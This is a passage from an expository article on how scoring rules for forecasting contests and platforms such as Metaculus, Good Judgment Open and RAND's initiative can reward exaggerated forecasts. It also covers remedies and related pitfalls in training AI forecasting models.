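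An organiser who uses multiplicative weights can trade some honesty for a better chance of rewarding skill. In a contest with 100 forecasters and 2,000 independent questions, a forecaster who beats each of the others by 0.05 points per question finishes 100 points ahead. With η at 0.0025, this forecaster wins only 1.3% of the time, barely more than the 1% chance in an even lottery. Raising η to 0.05 increases the chance to 60%, and under the weight formula a forecaster's best report is still within four percentage points of their belief. The highest-score rule would almost certainly pick this forecaster if everyone were honest.

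Frongillo and colleagues give a reason to keep η low even if small misreports do little harm. Entrants may spend time modelling competitors instead of improving their forecasts, as Landgraf did for part of his winning Kaggle entry, and a smaller η reduces what they can gain by doing so.

The method works better when a decision maker can follow different experts over time instead of awarding one prize. Each round, the algorithm uses the scores so far to draw an expert to follow, and each expert wants to be chosen. Earlier work guaranteed honesty only from experts who cared about nothing beyond the next round. Frongillo and colleagues let experts plan further ahead and still limit how far the algorithm falls short of what the best expert's true beliefs would have scored. With ten experts and scores from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most 0.096 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.0096 after a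 million.

A contest needs even more questions when the questions are related. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) lets each question depend strongly on a block of up to b questions, counting itself, as neighbouring districts in an election might. All the questions outside the block may together change its probability only slightly. Multiplicative weights then needs a number of questions proportional to b². For 100 forecasters and the same target as in the table, the theorem requires 387,000 questions when b is 1 and 39 million when b is 10. It also requires that the questions outside a block change a probability by less than half a percentage point, which a national swing between parties could easily exceed.

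As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no meaningful competition has used either I-ELF or the online-learning design. They think one important reason is that both rely on randomness. Their alternative, WOMAC, is deterministic. For each forecaster and question, it uses the other questions to find the best way to combine the other forecasters' predictions, then scores the forecaster against that combination instead of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 6% to an event with a 5% chance, and the event happens. The ordinary Brier penalty is 0.88, but the penalty against a combined forecast of 4% is 0.0004. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted people's performance on held-out questions better than ordinary scores did.

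There is no proof that WOMAC rewards honest reporting, however, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that its incentives are hard to analyse directly. It clearly risks encouraging conformity, because someone who believes 80% but expects the combined forecast to be 70% gets the best average score by reporting 70%.

### Paying the winning chance as a training reward

A contest needs a lottery because it has one indivisible prize. A training process can give a model any number as its reward, so it can use the winning chance f_i itself as the reward. Without the lottery, ELF is a peer score, rescaled and raised by a constant. With Metaculus's peer score, which cannot exceed 691, the reward would be (1 + peer score/691)/n.

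Keeping the draw would make the reward much noisier. Suppose a model's evidence supports 80% on each of many questions, its rival says 90%, and its trainers compare the rewards for answering 80% and 95%. The honest answer's chance of winning is 1.1 percentage points higher on average. If the reward is the chance of winning itself, this difference matches its typical sampling error after about 30 questions. If the reward is 1 for winning a draw and 0 for losing it, with separate draws for the two answers, that takes about 4,000 questions.

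Using a model's winning chance under multiplicative weights as its training reward would also be a mistake, because the rule's curve would bring back a small incentive to misreport. The curve helps a contest concentrate the prize on the best forecasters, but a training process that rewards every model doesn't need to do that. Developers who later keep only the best-scoring model still face the contest's problem of telling skill from luck.

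## Averaging scores over time when a question can end early

Most of the contests described so far score one forecast per question. Forecasting platforms usually keep a question open for weeks or months and let people change their forecasts as news arrives, so they must decide which of each person's forecasts to count. In 2016, Metaculus chose to count all of them, weighting each by how long it stood. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) explains that this rewards people for being right for as long as possible, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end."

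### Scoring every day a forecast stands

Metaculus gives the example of a question that stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second, 70% on the third, nothing new on the fourth and 80% on the fifth. On the scale where 50% earns zero, the daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the forecaster receives their average, +27. The fourth day's score is +49 because the 70% forecast continues to be scored until the forecaster replaces it.

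Counting the days before someone's first forecast as zero rewards forecasting early. Someone who believes 80% expects +28 for each day on that scale. If the question is open for 100 days and the belief doesn't change, entering it on the first day earns +28 on average, and waiting 50 days earns +14. With a peer score, the same reasoning applies only to people who expect to beat their rivals, because the average rival scores zero.

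A raw Brier penalty would have the opposite effect, because a zero for an absent day would be a perfect score. Platforms that use it therefore subtract the crowd's penalty first. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) give one such formula in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*. It was used by Cultivate Labs, whose software ran both Good Judgment Open and the researchers' own site in St. Gallen. For each day a person has a forecast standing, the formula subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from that person's own. It averages these differences, then multiplies the average by the participation rate, which is the share of the question's open days on which the person had a forecast standing. Beating the median by 0.1 every day is worth 0.1 to someone who had a forecast standing throughout and 0.05 to someone who joined halfway through.

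### What happens when the event comes early

The participation rate causes trouble when a question can end before its deadline. Sempere and Lawsen describe a question planned for 100 days that resolves after ten. Anyone who forecast during those ten days gets a participation rate of 100%, although they covered only a tenth of the planned period. Leaving out the crowd's score, which they treat as beyond the forecaster's control, they write the penalty as

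$$\frac{1}{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{open}}}\int_{t_{\text{start}}}^{t_{\text{end}}}\big(p(t)-x\big)^2\,dt,$$

where p(t) is the forecast standing at time t, t_start is when the forecaster began, and t_end is when the question actually ended. For many questions, such as whether a leader will leave office or two companies will announce a deal, t_end depends on the answer. Yes can come at any time, but No has to wait for the deadline.

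Their theorem 5 shows how much this matters. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves No after a year. An honest forecaster says 10% for two weeks and 0% from then on. But consider someone who says p for the first two weeks. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, and the penalty is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they are only two weeks out of 52. The expected penalty is

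$$0.1\,(1-p)^2+0.9\times\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%.

The formula for outcome-dependent weights gives the same answer without calculus. The first two weeks have a weight of 1 if the event happens and 1/26 if it doesn't, so the ratio of the weights is 26. Multiplying the honest odds of 1 to 9 by 26 gives odds of 26 to 9, which is a probability of 26/35, or 74.3%. The honest 10% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.081, and the 74% forecast lowers it to 0.026.

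Sempere and Lawsen call the distortion practically unbounded because the ratio of the weights grows with the length of the question, but their example overstates it. They consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance later, and give 99.86% as the best report. That calculation leaves out the 1% probability. The ratio of the weights is 730, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 730 to 99, so the best report is 88%.

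Both examples put all the risk at the start. Many real risks are spread out, so suppose the 10% chance is divided evenly over the 365 days of the year. The first day's forecast then has its full weight if the event happens that day, half if it happens the next day, a third the day after, and 1/365 if it never happens. On average, the weight if the event happens is about 6.5 times the weight if it doesn't, so the best report on the first day is 42%. After a month, the best report is about 22%, while the honest one is 9%. But exaggerating this way lowers the expected penalty for the whole year by only about 6%. Sempere and Lawsen also found that the effect on the score is small when the right forecast declines gradually. A person would have trouble noticing a gain this small in their own results.

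One proposed improvement to the formula would make the flaw worse. Schuler and colleagues objected that the Cultivate Labs score penalizes a bad forecast more if someone makes it early, when less information is available. In their two-day example, the penalty for saying 25% for an event that happens is 0.5 if the forecast stands for both days and 0.25 if it stands only for the second. They proposed weighting each day's error by the square root of the day's number, so that late errors count more, and giving the worst possible penalty for days without a forecast. But they still divide by the total weight of the days the question was open, which depends on when the question ends. In the example with the two weeks, the weight ratio would rise from 26 to about 127, and the best first report from 74% to 93%.

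### Signs of the flaw on real platforms

Sempere and Lawsen looked for this pattern in a Good Judgment Open question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They thought the crowd's forecast started too high. They compared it with two simple curves that fall as time runs out, and its shape was very different from both. One curve started at 66%. The other used Laplace's rule, which estimates the risk from the 2,346 days Prayut had already been in office and gives about 7% for a period of 182 days.

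This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one question, chosen because it fits, and nobody knows what the right forecast was. Laplace's rule also ignores the news. The question opened in October 2020, when large crowds in Bangkok were demanding Prayut's resignation, so forecasters had a reason unrelated to scoring to start high and come down when the protests failed. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone inflated their forecasts on purpose. They suggest that people may have learned from their scores to start too high, or that those who happened to do so ranked highest. A better test would compare many questions that can end early with similar ones that cannot, and see whether early forecasts are too high only on the first kind.

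The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. It improved the crowd's average forecast by "extremizing" it, which means moving it further from 50%. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that some of that improvement may have come from the scoring rule. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's life and can't happen later, the weight ratio is 2. Saying 75% instead of 60% then lowers the expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.150, whereas under an ordinary Brier score it would raise the expected penalty from 0.240 to 0.2625. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published results was small. One reason to agree is that the flaw favours whichever answer can end the question early, usually Yes, while extremizing also moves low forecasts down, for example from 30% to 15%, so the flaw could explain at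 most the gains from upward adjustments.

The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants voted not to correct it. It also said that the private platform used by its Superforecasters has a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public site, Good Judgment Open, has changed its formula since 2021.

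CSET-Foretell, the other main platform they criticised, began at Georgetown University, then became INFER at the University of Maryland and later the RAND Forecasting Initiative at the research institute RAND. According to its archive, the programme has ended, after 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on it. The archive still ranks them by relative Brier score. For rolling questions, such as whether Iran would strike US forces "in the next six months", RAND later scored each month's forecasts separately. This probably reduced the problem, whether or not that was the purpose. Because a month is much shorter than a year, an early ending can inflate the weight of the first two weeks only about twofold. If the year in theorem 5 were divided into months that were scored separately and the scores added up, the best first report would be about 19% instead of 74%.

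### Score truncation

Metaculus keeps the average over time but always divides by the planned length of the question. If a question ends early, every moment between the resolution and the scheduled close counts as a score of zero. Metaculus calls this "score truncation". (Confusingly, Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same repair under the heading "Do not truncate the participation rate".)

This works because each day acts as a separate question with its own proper score. Honest reporting is optimal on each day, and it remains optimal for the sum as long as the organiser fixes each day's weight in advance. In theorem 5, the first two weeks now have a weight of 2/52 whether or not the event happens, so the ratio of the weights is 1 and the best first report is 10%. The zeros after an early ending depend on the outcome, but they don't distort the incentive because no forecast can affect them.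 The weights can also differ between days. For example, an organiser who cares most about early warning could give the first month double weight, provided that they choose that weight in advance.

Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a performance review this week. Alex thinks there is a 20% chance of failing it and being fired immediately. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecasts of being fired are 24% this week and 5% for the remaining 51 weeks. The table compares these with forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

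| Strategy | Expected score if the average stops when Alex is fired | Expected score with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 24% in the first week, then 5% | +36 | +56 |
| 99% in the first week, then 5% | +68 | +48 |

Without truncation, the weight formula gives 93%, rather than 99%, as the best misreport for the first week, with an expected score of about +70.

Under truncation, forecasters can be right and still score almost nothing. If Alex says 99% and loses the job that week, the score is about +2 out of a possible 100. Sempere and Lawsen report that this surprised new users of Metaculus often enough that the site added an entry to its FAQ. Someone who correctly warned of an early event does seem to deserve more credit than someone who correctly said for a year that nothing would happen. But giving a large reward for such a warning only when it comes true is what makes it advantageous to report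 93%.

### Forecasts that nobody updates

The argument for truncation assumes that people can give a separate forecast for each day, but many people forecast once and never come back. For them, the other rule rewards honest forecasts and truncation does not.

Take the event from theorem 5 again, but suppose the forecaster enters p on the first day and leaves it there until the question ends. Under truncation, the forecast stands for two weeks out of 52 if the event happens, and for the whole year if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

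$$0.1\times\tfrac{2}{52}\,(1-p)^2+0.9\,p^2.$$

The weight ratio is now 1/26, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 234. The best report is 1/235, or about 0.4%. An honest report of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.0121, more than three times the 0.0038 for the best report.

Under the participation-weighted rule, the forecast covers the question's whole life in either case. Both weights are 1, so the expected penalty is

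$$0.1\,(1-p)^2+0.9\,p^2,$$

and the best report is the honest 10%.

The 0.4% is the average of the right forecasts over the time the question can be expected to stay open. The right forecast is 10% for the first two weeks and 0% after that. The question has a 90% chance of staying open for another 50 weeks, which adds an expected 45 weeks, so the calculation is (2 × 10%)/(2 + 45). A single forecast used throughout should therefore be close to zero, but 0.4% is still a misreport if anyone reads it on the first day as the chance that the event will happen.

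Most people fall between the two extremes. The next table gives the best first report for someone who might return after two weeks to change the forecast to 0%.

| Chance of returning after two weeks | Best first report with truncation | Best first report under the participation-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 74% |
| 90% | 3.1% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 18% |
| 0% | 0.4% | 10% |

Which rule rewards honest forecasts therefore depends on whether people update them. Truncation rewards honesty from a forecaster who reliably updates, but someone with even a 10% chance of forgetting scores better by reporting 3% than an honest 10%. The participation-weighted rule rewards honesty only from someone who never updates. An organiser usually has both kinds of forecaster on the same question, and neither average rewards honesty from both. Designers who score AI agents over time, as FutureSim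 does, face the same choice, but they at least know how often each agent can revise its answer.

Truncation is still the better default for a platform that wants current forecasts, because its remaining fault shrinks as people update more often and disappears with perfect updating. Under the participation-weighted rule, by contrast, more diligent updating strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) asked participants to update several times a month and noted that the most accurate forecasters tend to update more often than average.

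A platform can also let forecasters withdraw from a question. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), nobody could do so in 2022. By 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative allowed it, and those who withdrew received no further scores on that question. With day weights fixed in advance, someone who forecasts 10% and quits within the first two weeks has no reason to report a different number, though a forecast that stands for one day out of 364 can earn only a tiny part of the available score. With the participation-weighted rule, quitting would restore the incentive to report 74%, because the single day would count as one of 14 if the event happened and as one of 364 if it didn't, again a ratio of 26.

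Another option is to let forecasters submit a schedule instead of a single number. If they could enter "10% for two weeks, then 0%" on the first day, they would need to return only if there was news. This would account for the passage of time, which is the only problem in this example, but it wouldn't help with a forecast that goes stale because the world has changed.

### Coverage and spot scores

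Some tournaments reward coverage, the share of the time a contestant has a forecast standing, separately from accuracy. Metaculus's older rules did this by multiplying the exponential of a contestant's total score by their coverage. Someone with half a rival's coverage therefore needed a total score about 0.69 higher (the natural logarithm of 2) to tie.

Coverage doesn't depend on the probability entered, so it doesn't favour one number over another, but it rewards a careless forecast as much as a careful one. Somebody who enters a probability when the question opens and never returns has full coverage, and is also the person for whom honest reporting lowers their expected score when the question can end early.

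Metaculus has considered using coverage differently, as a weight in its ranking by average peer score. Currently, a score of +10 lowers an average of +20, even if the forecaster scored only +10 because they joined halfway through the question, and beat rivals by 20 points at every moment from then on. Weighting each question by coverage would keep the average at +20. This would remove the penalty for joining late, but also the reward for joining early.

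This change could also reintroduce the old flaw. If coverage stopped accumulating when a question resolved early, the total weight in the denominator would depend on the outcome. With 40 other fully covered questions in the average, the effect would be negligible, because the weight ratio in theorem 5 would be 1.024, which moves an honest forecast of 10% to 10.2%. For a newcomer with no other questions, and no imaginary ones to fill out the average, the ratio would be the full 26.

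A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, so it involves no averaging. On Metaculus, that moment is normally when the crowd's forecast stops being hidden, a few days after the question opens. In theorem 5 nothing can happen that early, so people would do best by saying 10%, whether or not they update later.

Scoring the forecast that stands at a single moment works only if that moment comes early. Metaculus has also suggested scoring whatever forecast is standing 10% of the way through a question's life, to give people more time to enter one. For a year-long question, that is just after week five. If the question in theorem 5 is still open then, the answer is certain to be No. Someone who forecasts once, on the first day, should therefore say 0%, because the forecast will be scored only if the event hasn't happened by then.

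A spot score removes the incentive to keep forecasts current. Metaculus thinks scoring one-off forecasts works well when everybody predicts at the same time, but it uses time-averaging because it wants to offer the public accurate forecasts in real time. A spot score also gives no credit for being right before the chosen moment, so people can wait until just before it, when they have the most information. But it measures judgement without also measuring how much free time somebody has. Metaculus acknowledges that people with good judgement can get poor time-averaged scores if they forget to update.

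The organiser must choose the moment by the calendar, not by counting back from the end of the question. If a contest scored only the last forecast before the question resolved, then in the setting of theorem 5, a forecast made in the first two weeks and later updated would count only if the event happened. The forecaster should therefore say 100% and switch to 0% on the first day after the danger had passed. Metaculus once used a milder version of this rule, a 50% bonus for each person's final forecast, which applied only when a question reached its scheduled close without resolving early. For a question about whether something will happen by a deadline, that nearly always means the answer is No, so the bonus gave people a reason to make their last forecasts a little too low. Metaculus dropped it after users complained, judging that it had more drawbacks than benefits.

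## Discounted rewards and forecasts of when something happens

A platform that fixes the weight of every day in advance can still encourage exaggeration if its forecasters care when they receive their points. When a question resolves as soon as the event happens, points arrive sooner for a Yes than for a No, so a forecaster who prefers early rewards has a reason to overstate the probability of Yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) derives the best report for such a forecaster and looks for the effect in real forecasts.

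### Why an early payoff raises the forecast

In their example, Alice and Bob play a series in which the first to win two games wins. Alice has won the first game, and a forecaster has to say how likely she is to win the series. She could do so in game two, whereas Bob cannot win before game three. The forecaster receives a proper score as soon as the series ends, and values a score received after game two at 1 + r times the same score received after game three. The best report is then

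$$G=\frac{E+P\,r}{1+P\,r}.$$

Here G is the stated probability that Alice wins the series, E is the probability the forecaster believes, P is the believed probability that she wins it in game two, and r is the extra value of being rewarded early. If P or r is zero, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting E.

Suppose each remaining game is a coin toss. Alice then has a 50% chance of winning the series in game two and a further 25% chance of winning it in game three, so E is 75% and P is 50%. If r is 0.1, the best report is 0.80/1.05, or 76.2%. If an early reward is worth twice as much as a late one, r is 1 and the best report is 83.3%. The earlier formula for outcome-dependent weights gives the same answers, because a win for Alice has a higher average weight than a loss.

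The direction of the bias depends on which answer can come early. A forecaster asked for Bob's chances would do best to report less than the honest 25%. The direction is unclear on some questions, such as whether a particular manager will become a company's next chief executive, because the company could appoint that manager or someone else at any time.

Score truncation doesn't remove this incentive. It gives each day a fixed share of the score, but if the platform credits the total when the question resolves, the forecaster still receives it sooner when the answer is Yes.

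The same problem affects people who forecast when something will happen by giving a probability for every possible date. A common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At each moment, it takes the squared gap between the stated probability that the event has happened by then and the truth, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. It then adds up these gaps over the whole period, so lower is better. The score is proper, and an organiser can calculate it as soon as the event happens. But if the organiser also pays at once, and the value of a reward shrinks at a rate r, the best report is

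$$G(t)=F(t)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{-rT}\mid T\le t]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-rT}]},$$

where T is the time of the event, F(t) is the believed probability that it happens by time t, and G(t) is the probability to report. In words, the forecaster should multiply the probability of each date by the value of a reward paid on that date, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The reported chance that the event has happened by any given date is therefore never lower than the believed one. The theorem holds for any pattern of discounting in which later rewards never count for more.

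Suppose an event is certain to happen within a year and is equally likely on every day, and the forecaster values a reward at the end of the year half as much as one at the start. The probability that the event happens in the first six months is 50%, but the forecaster maximizes its expected discounted reward by reporting 59%. As the discount rate grows without limit, the optimal report puts all the probability on the earliest possible date.

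### Evidence from Metaculus

Metaculus awards reputation points soon after its moderators settle a question, so forecasters get their points sooner when the event happens early. Hoga and Lehmann sorted by hand all 2,005 yes-or-no questions in the platform's data in August 2024. They classed 775 as fixed-date questions, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 were open-date questions on which only a Yes could come early, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. On 197 questions only a No could come early, and the remaining 235 were ambiguous.

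Nobody can observe what forecasters really believed, so the study compared their calibration on the two main kinds of question, fixed-date and open-date. It used 215,581 forecasts from 202 people, each of whom had made at least 80 forecasts across at least 40 questions of each kind. When they said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on open-date ones.

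Differences in topic could have caused this gap. Elections accounted for 25.3% of the fixed-date forecasts but 2.8% of the open-date ones, while technology accounted for 3.2% of the fixed-date forecasts and 10.5% of the open-date ones. If people are too optimistic about technology, open-date forecasts will look too high whatever the rewards. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely each question was to have an open date, and gave more weight to unusual cases, such as fixed-date questions about technology.

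The two kinds of question might also attract different people, so the study fitted two straight lines for each forecaster, one for each kind of question, relating stated probabilities to how often the events happened. It then averaged the differences between the lines across all 202 forecasters. The gap remained after either adjustment, and weighting by topic hardly changed the within-person result. The table shows what the final averaged lines imply.

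| How often the events happen | Average forecast on fixed-date questions | Average forecast on open-date questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The last figure is impossible because it comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. Open-date events never happened more than 90% of the time, even when people were almost certain they would.

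The gap also remained when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last. Miscalibration made the forecasts less accurate, adding about 0.011 to the average Brier score on open-date questions and 0.0023 on fixed-date ones. The study reports p-values below 0.001, but these probably overstate the certainty, because the 202 people answered many of the same questions and a run of unlucky outcomes would have affected all of them at once.

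### Impatience or mistaken beliefs

These results are good evidence that forecasts of open-date events on Metaculus are too high, but weaker evidence that impatience is the cause, because people may honestly overestimate how soon things will happen. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their main comparison cannot separate such a bias from a preference for early rewards, so they also examine the 197 questions that could resolve early only as No. An example is whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, since a team can be knocked out in any round but can win only in the final. Impatience should make these forecasts too low, and on average they were lower than fixed-date forecasts with the same frequency of Yes outcomes. However, Hoga and Lehmann call this pattern "not as clear cut", and most of the questions were about sport.

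They consider it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse direction in this way. That is a good argument against a general tendency to say Yes, but a less convincing one against a tendency to overestimate how soon things change. Someone with that bias would overestimate the chances of both an early dissolution of parliament and an early defeat for Germany. The second mistake would lower the forecast probability that Germany wins, just as impatience would.

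The size of the gap also suggests that impatience is not the whole explanation. A Yes would have to count about 1.6 times as much as a No to move a forecast from 70.4% to 79.1%. The median forecast horizon in the study was 118 days. Even if forecasters had received the reward for every Yes at once and for every No after 118 days, the reward would have to lose about three-quarters of its value in a year to produce that ratio. With the mean horizon of 227 days, it would have to lose about half. The smaller gap for events that happen 30% of the time would require a loss of 38% a year over the median horizon. Some people may be that impatient for reputation points, but mistaken beliefs probably account for part of the gap.

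Hoga and Lehmann suspect instead that their data understate what fully strategic forecasters would do, because people like to be honest and may not notice that they could gain by exaggerating. They found no clear relationship between how much someone forecast and how much they exaggerated, so there is little sign that people learn to exaggerate from their scores. An experiment could test whether impatience is the cause by giving two groups the same open-date questions and paying one group when each question resolves and the other on a fixed date. If it is, only the first group's forecasts should be too high.

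### Four possible remedies

An organiser could offset the discount by multiplying a reward paid at time t by e^{rt}. The organiser would need to know how impatient each forecaster is, and the points would be harder to understand.

A simpler remedy is to turn open-date questions into fixed-date ones. The organiser asks whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January, rather than when it will invade, and rewards nobody before that date. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best option in most fields. But people may not care about a reward that is decades away, and asking about a nearer date yields no information about the long term. Asking about several dates gives only a coarse picture of the timing. An organiser also cannot delay the credit that a public intellectual receives on social media when a prediction comes true.

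Abolishing rewards would remove the incentive to exaggerate along with the incentive to be accurate. It would also be hard to do, since reputation still mattered on Metaculus even though most forecasts there earned no money.

Finally, readers could correct the forecasts afterwards, for example by treating 79% on an open-date question as 70%. To do this, they would need to know how much the forecasters exaggerate, and Hoga and Lehmann do not expect the size of the effect on Metaculus to be a useful guide elsewhere.

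### Discounting in AI training

Developers often build a discount into reinforcement learning, so an AI model can face this incentive without having a human's impatience. A typical discount multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. The calculation below uses the theory to derive what would happen in training, because none of the training studies discussed here reports such a failure.

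Suppose the reward loses 1% of its value per calendar day. A question will resolve Yes on day 30 if the event happens and No on day 365 if it doesn't, and the evidence supports a probability of 10%. The reward keeps 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of its value after a Yes and 0.99³⁶⁵, or 2.6%, after a No. A Yes therefore counts about 29 times as much as a No in training, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 29 to 9. Training would favour a report of about 76%.

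Most current training, including that of Turtel and colleagues, doesn't discount in this way, because it uses events that are already over. Researchers can score a forecast of a past event immediately instead of waiting months or years, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. Any discount then applies to the steps the model takes while answering, such as searches or words. This might encourage shorter answers, but the discount on a given answer is the same for Yes and No.

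Live training need not cause the problem either. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening at 20:00 the system issued questions due to resolve the next day. At 20:30 the following evening it looked up the answers, calculated the negative Brier scores and updated the model. Since every reward arrives after the same delay, even a steep daily discount would not change the best report.

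The danger arises when each training step is one day of simulated time and the agent is rewarded when the question resolves. Goel and colleagues' FutureSim environment has daily steps, but they use it to evaluate agents and report no per-step discount. A developer who trained agents in a similar environment with an ordinary per-step discount could create the 76% problem by accident.

This problem would be easy to fix. The training program can wait for the outcome and then assign the reward to the day of the forecast, so that the discount is the same for Yes and No. It can also divide out the discount, which is Hoga and Lehmann's first remedy. That remedy is impractical for people because nobody knows their discount rates, but the developer sets the model's discount rate.

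### Judging only what has already happened

Outcome-dependent weights can also come from how evaluators choose which forecasts to examine. If the public examines forecasts mainly after a disaster, forecasters are rewarded for always predicting calamity, which Lerch and colleagues call the "forecaster's dilemma". Hoga and Lehmann note that discounting has the same structure, except that the extra weight comes from the forecaster's impatience instead of public attention.

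*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives half of all events a 20% chance and the other half an 80% chance. Among the events that happen, the average forecast is 68%. Someone who looks only at those events may wrongly conclude that the forecaster was too cautious, since all of them happened.

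A training set can have the same fault if it contains only questions that have already resolved. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 questions, each asking whether something will happen within a year of the question opening. Each event has a 10% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. Half of the questions opened more than a year ago, and 100 of these resolved Yes and 900 resolved No. The other half opened at a steady rate during the past year. About 50 of these have resolved Yes, but none have resolved No, because a question can't resolve No before its deadline. In total, 150 of the 1,050 resolved questions are Yes, so a model trained on them with a proper score will learn to forecast 14.3% for such events instead of 10%. If every question had opened within the past year, all the resolved ones would be Yes, and the model would learn to forecast 100%.

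Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early bias" and excluded 35 questions from their study to avoid it. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem in tests of AI models, which can sometimes deduce an answer from the fact that a question has resolved. Their example is a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. Given a test date in 2025, a model can rule out Yes because nobody could have confirmed it yet. They found that answers could be deduced this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now. In the example with 2,000 questions, this means dropping the 50 early Yes answers until their deadlines pass.

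The choice of forecast date can give away the answer even when every deadline has passed. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and set each forecast date between 7 and 90 days before the question resolved. Suppose a question has a deadline of 31 December, only a Yes can end it early, and the forecast date is 1 July. If "resolved" means the day the question was settled, it was settled by 29 September, so the answer must be Yes. A model could learn from many such cases that a distant deadline makes a Yes more likely. The 265 test questions used the same rule, so a good test score wouldn't expose the problem. Counting back from the scheduled deadline, or choosing the forecast date before looking at when the question resolved, would avoid it. It is unclear how much this affected the trained model, since many of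 the questions may have had fixed dates.

Missing answers can have a similar effect. Over five days, Han and colleagues' system discarded an average of 35.65% of its questions because it could not retrieve an answer in time. This is harmless if Yes and No answers go missing at the same rate. But if 20% of Yes answers and 40% of No answers were missing, the ratio of the Yes weight to the No weight would be 0.8/0.6, and a forecaster whose honest probability was 50% would score best on average by reporting 57%.

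### Scoring forecasts of timing at a fixed horizon

A model can forecast when an event will happen without being rewarded for getting the timing right. In March 2026 the forecasting company Mantic described such a model in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic trained it on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would occur before a given date. The model produces a distribution over when the event will next occur, and the training program calculates the Brier score of the probability that the distribution gives for the question's date. This is a proper reward for that one probability. But two distributions that both give a 30% chance by the deadline earn the same reward, even if one puts that 30% in the first week and the other puts it in the last.

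To reward the whole distribution, an evaluator has to decide how to treat events that have not happened by the time of scoring. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that leaving them out can favour a forecaster who predicts events too early. They simulated several forecasters and 10,000 products that last six months on average. Two of the forecasters had the same information about each product, but one used it correctly and the other, "PessimisticPenny", predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the pessimist had the better average CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better).

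The remedy is to include every product but add up the squared gaps only as far as a horizon τ that the evaluator has chosen in advance:

$$\int_0^\tau\big(\mathbf{1}\{s\ge T\}-F(s)\big)^2\,ds,$$

where F(s) is now the forecaster's stated probability that the event happens by time s, and the indicator is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by s?", added up over every s until the horizon. An event that hasn't happened by τ still counts, since the indicator is then 0 throughout. With a horizon of six months, the accurate forecaster scored 0.232 and the pessimist 0.275, which is the right order.

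The horizon has to apply equally whether or not the event happens before it. The survival-CRPS, a score from survival analysis, covers the whole distribution if the event happens before the horizon but only the part up to the horizon if it doesn't. In the same simulation, with a two-month horizon, it again ranked the pessimist ahead, by 0.005 to 0.007.

Hoga and Lehmann's theorem about timing uses the same fixed-horizon score, so it does not by itself solve the discounting problem. An impatient forecaster who is paid as soon as the event happens still has an incentive to report dates that are too early. If the organiser instead pays everyone at τ, the discount is the same whatever the outcome, so honest reporting is optimal again. A single payment at τ can also reward the whole distribution up to that date, which avoids one drawback of turning open-date questions into fixed-date ones.

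Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology applied the method to two systems that forecast when rivers will flood. The systems issued seven-day forecasts at 665 times, and in more than 81% of these cases the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days, so scoring only the floods would have discarded most of the evidence. Under the horizon score, the two systems' average penalties for minor floods were 3.29 and 3.74 hours.

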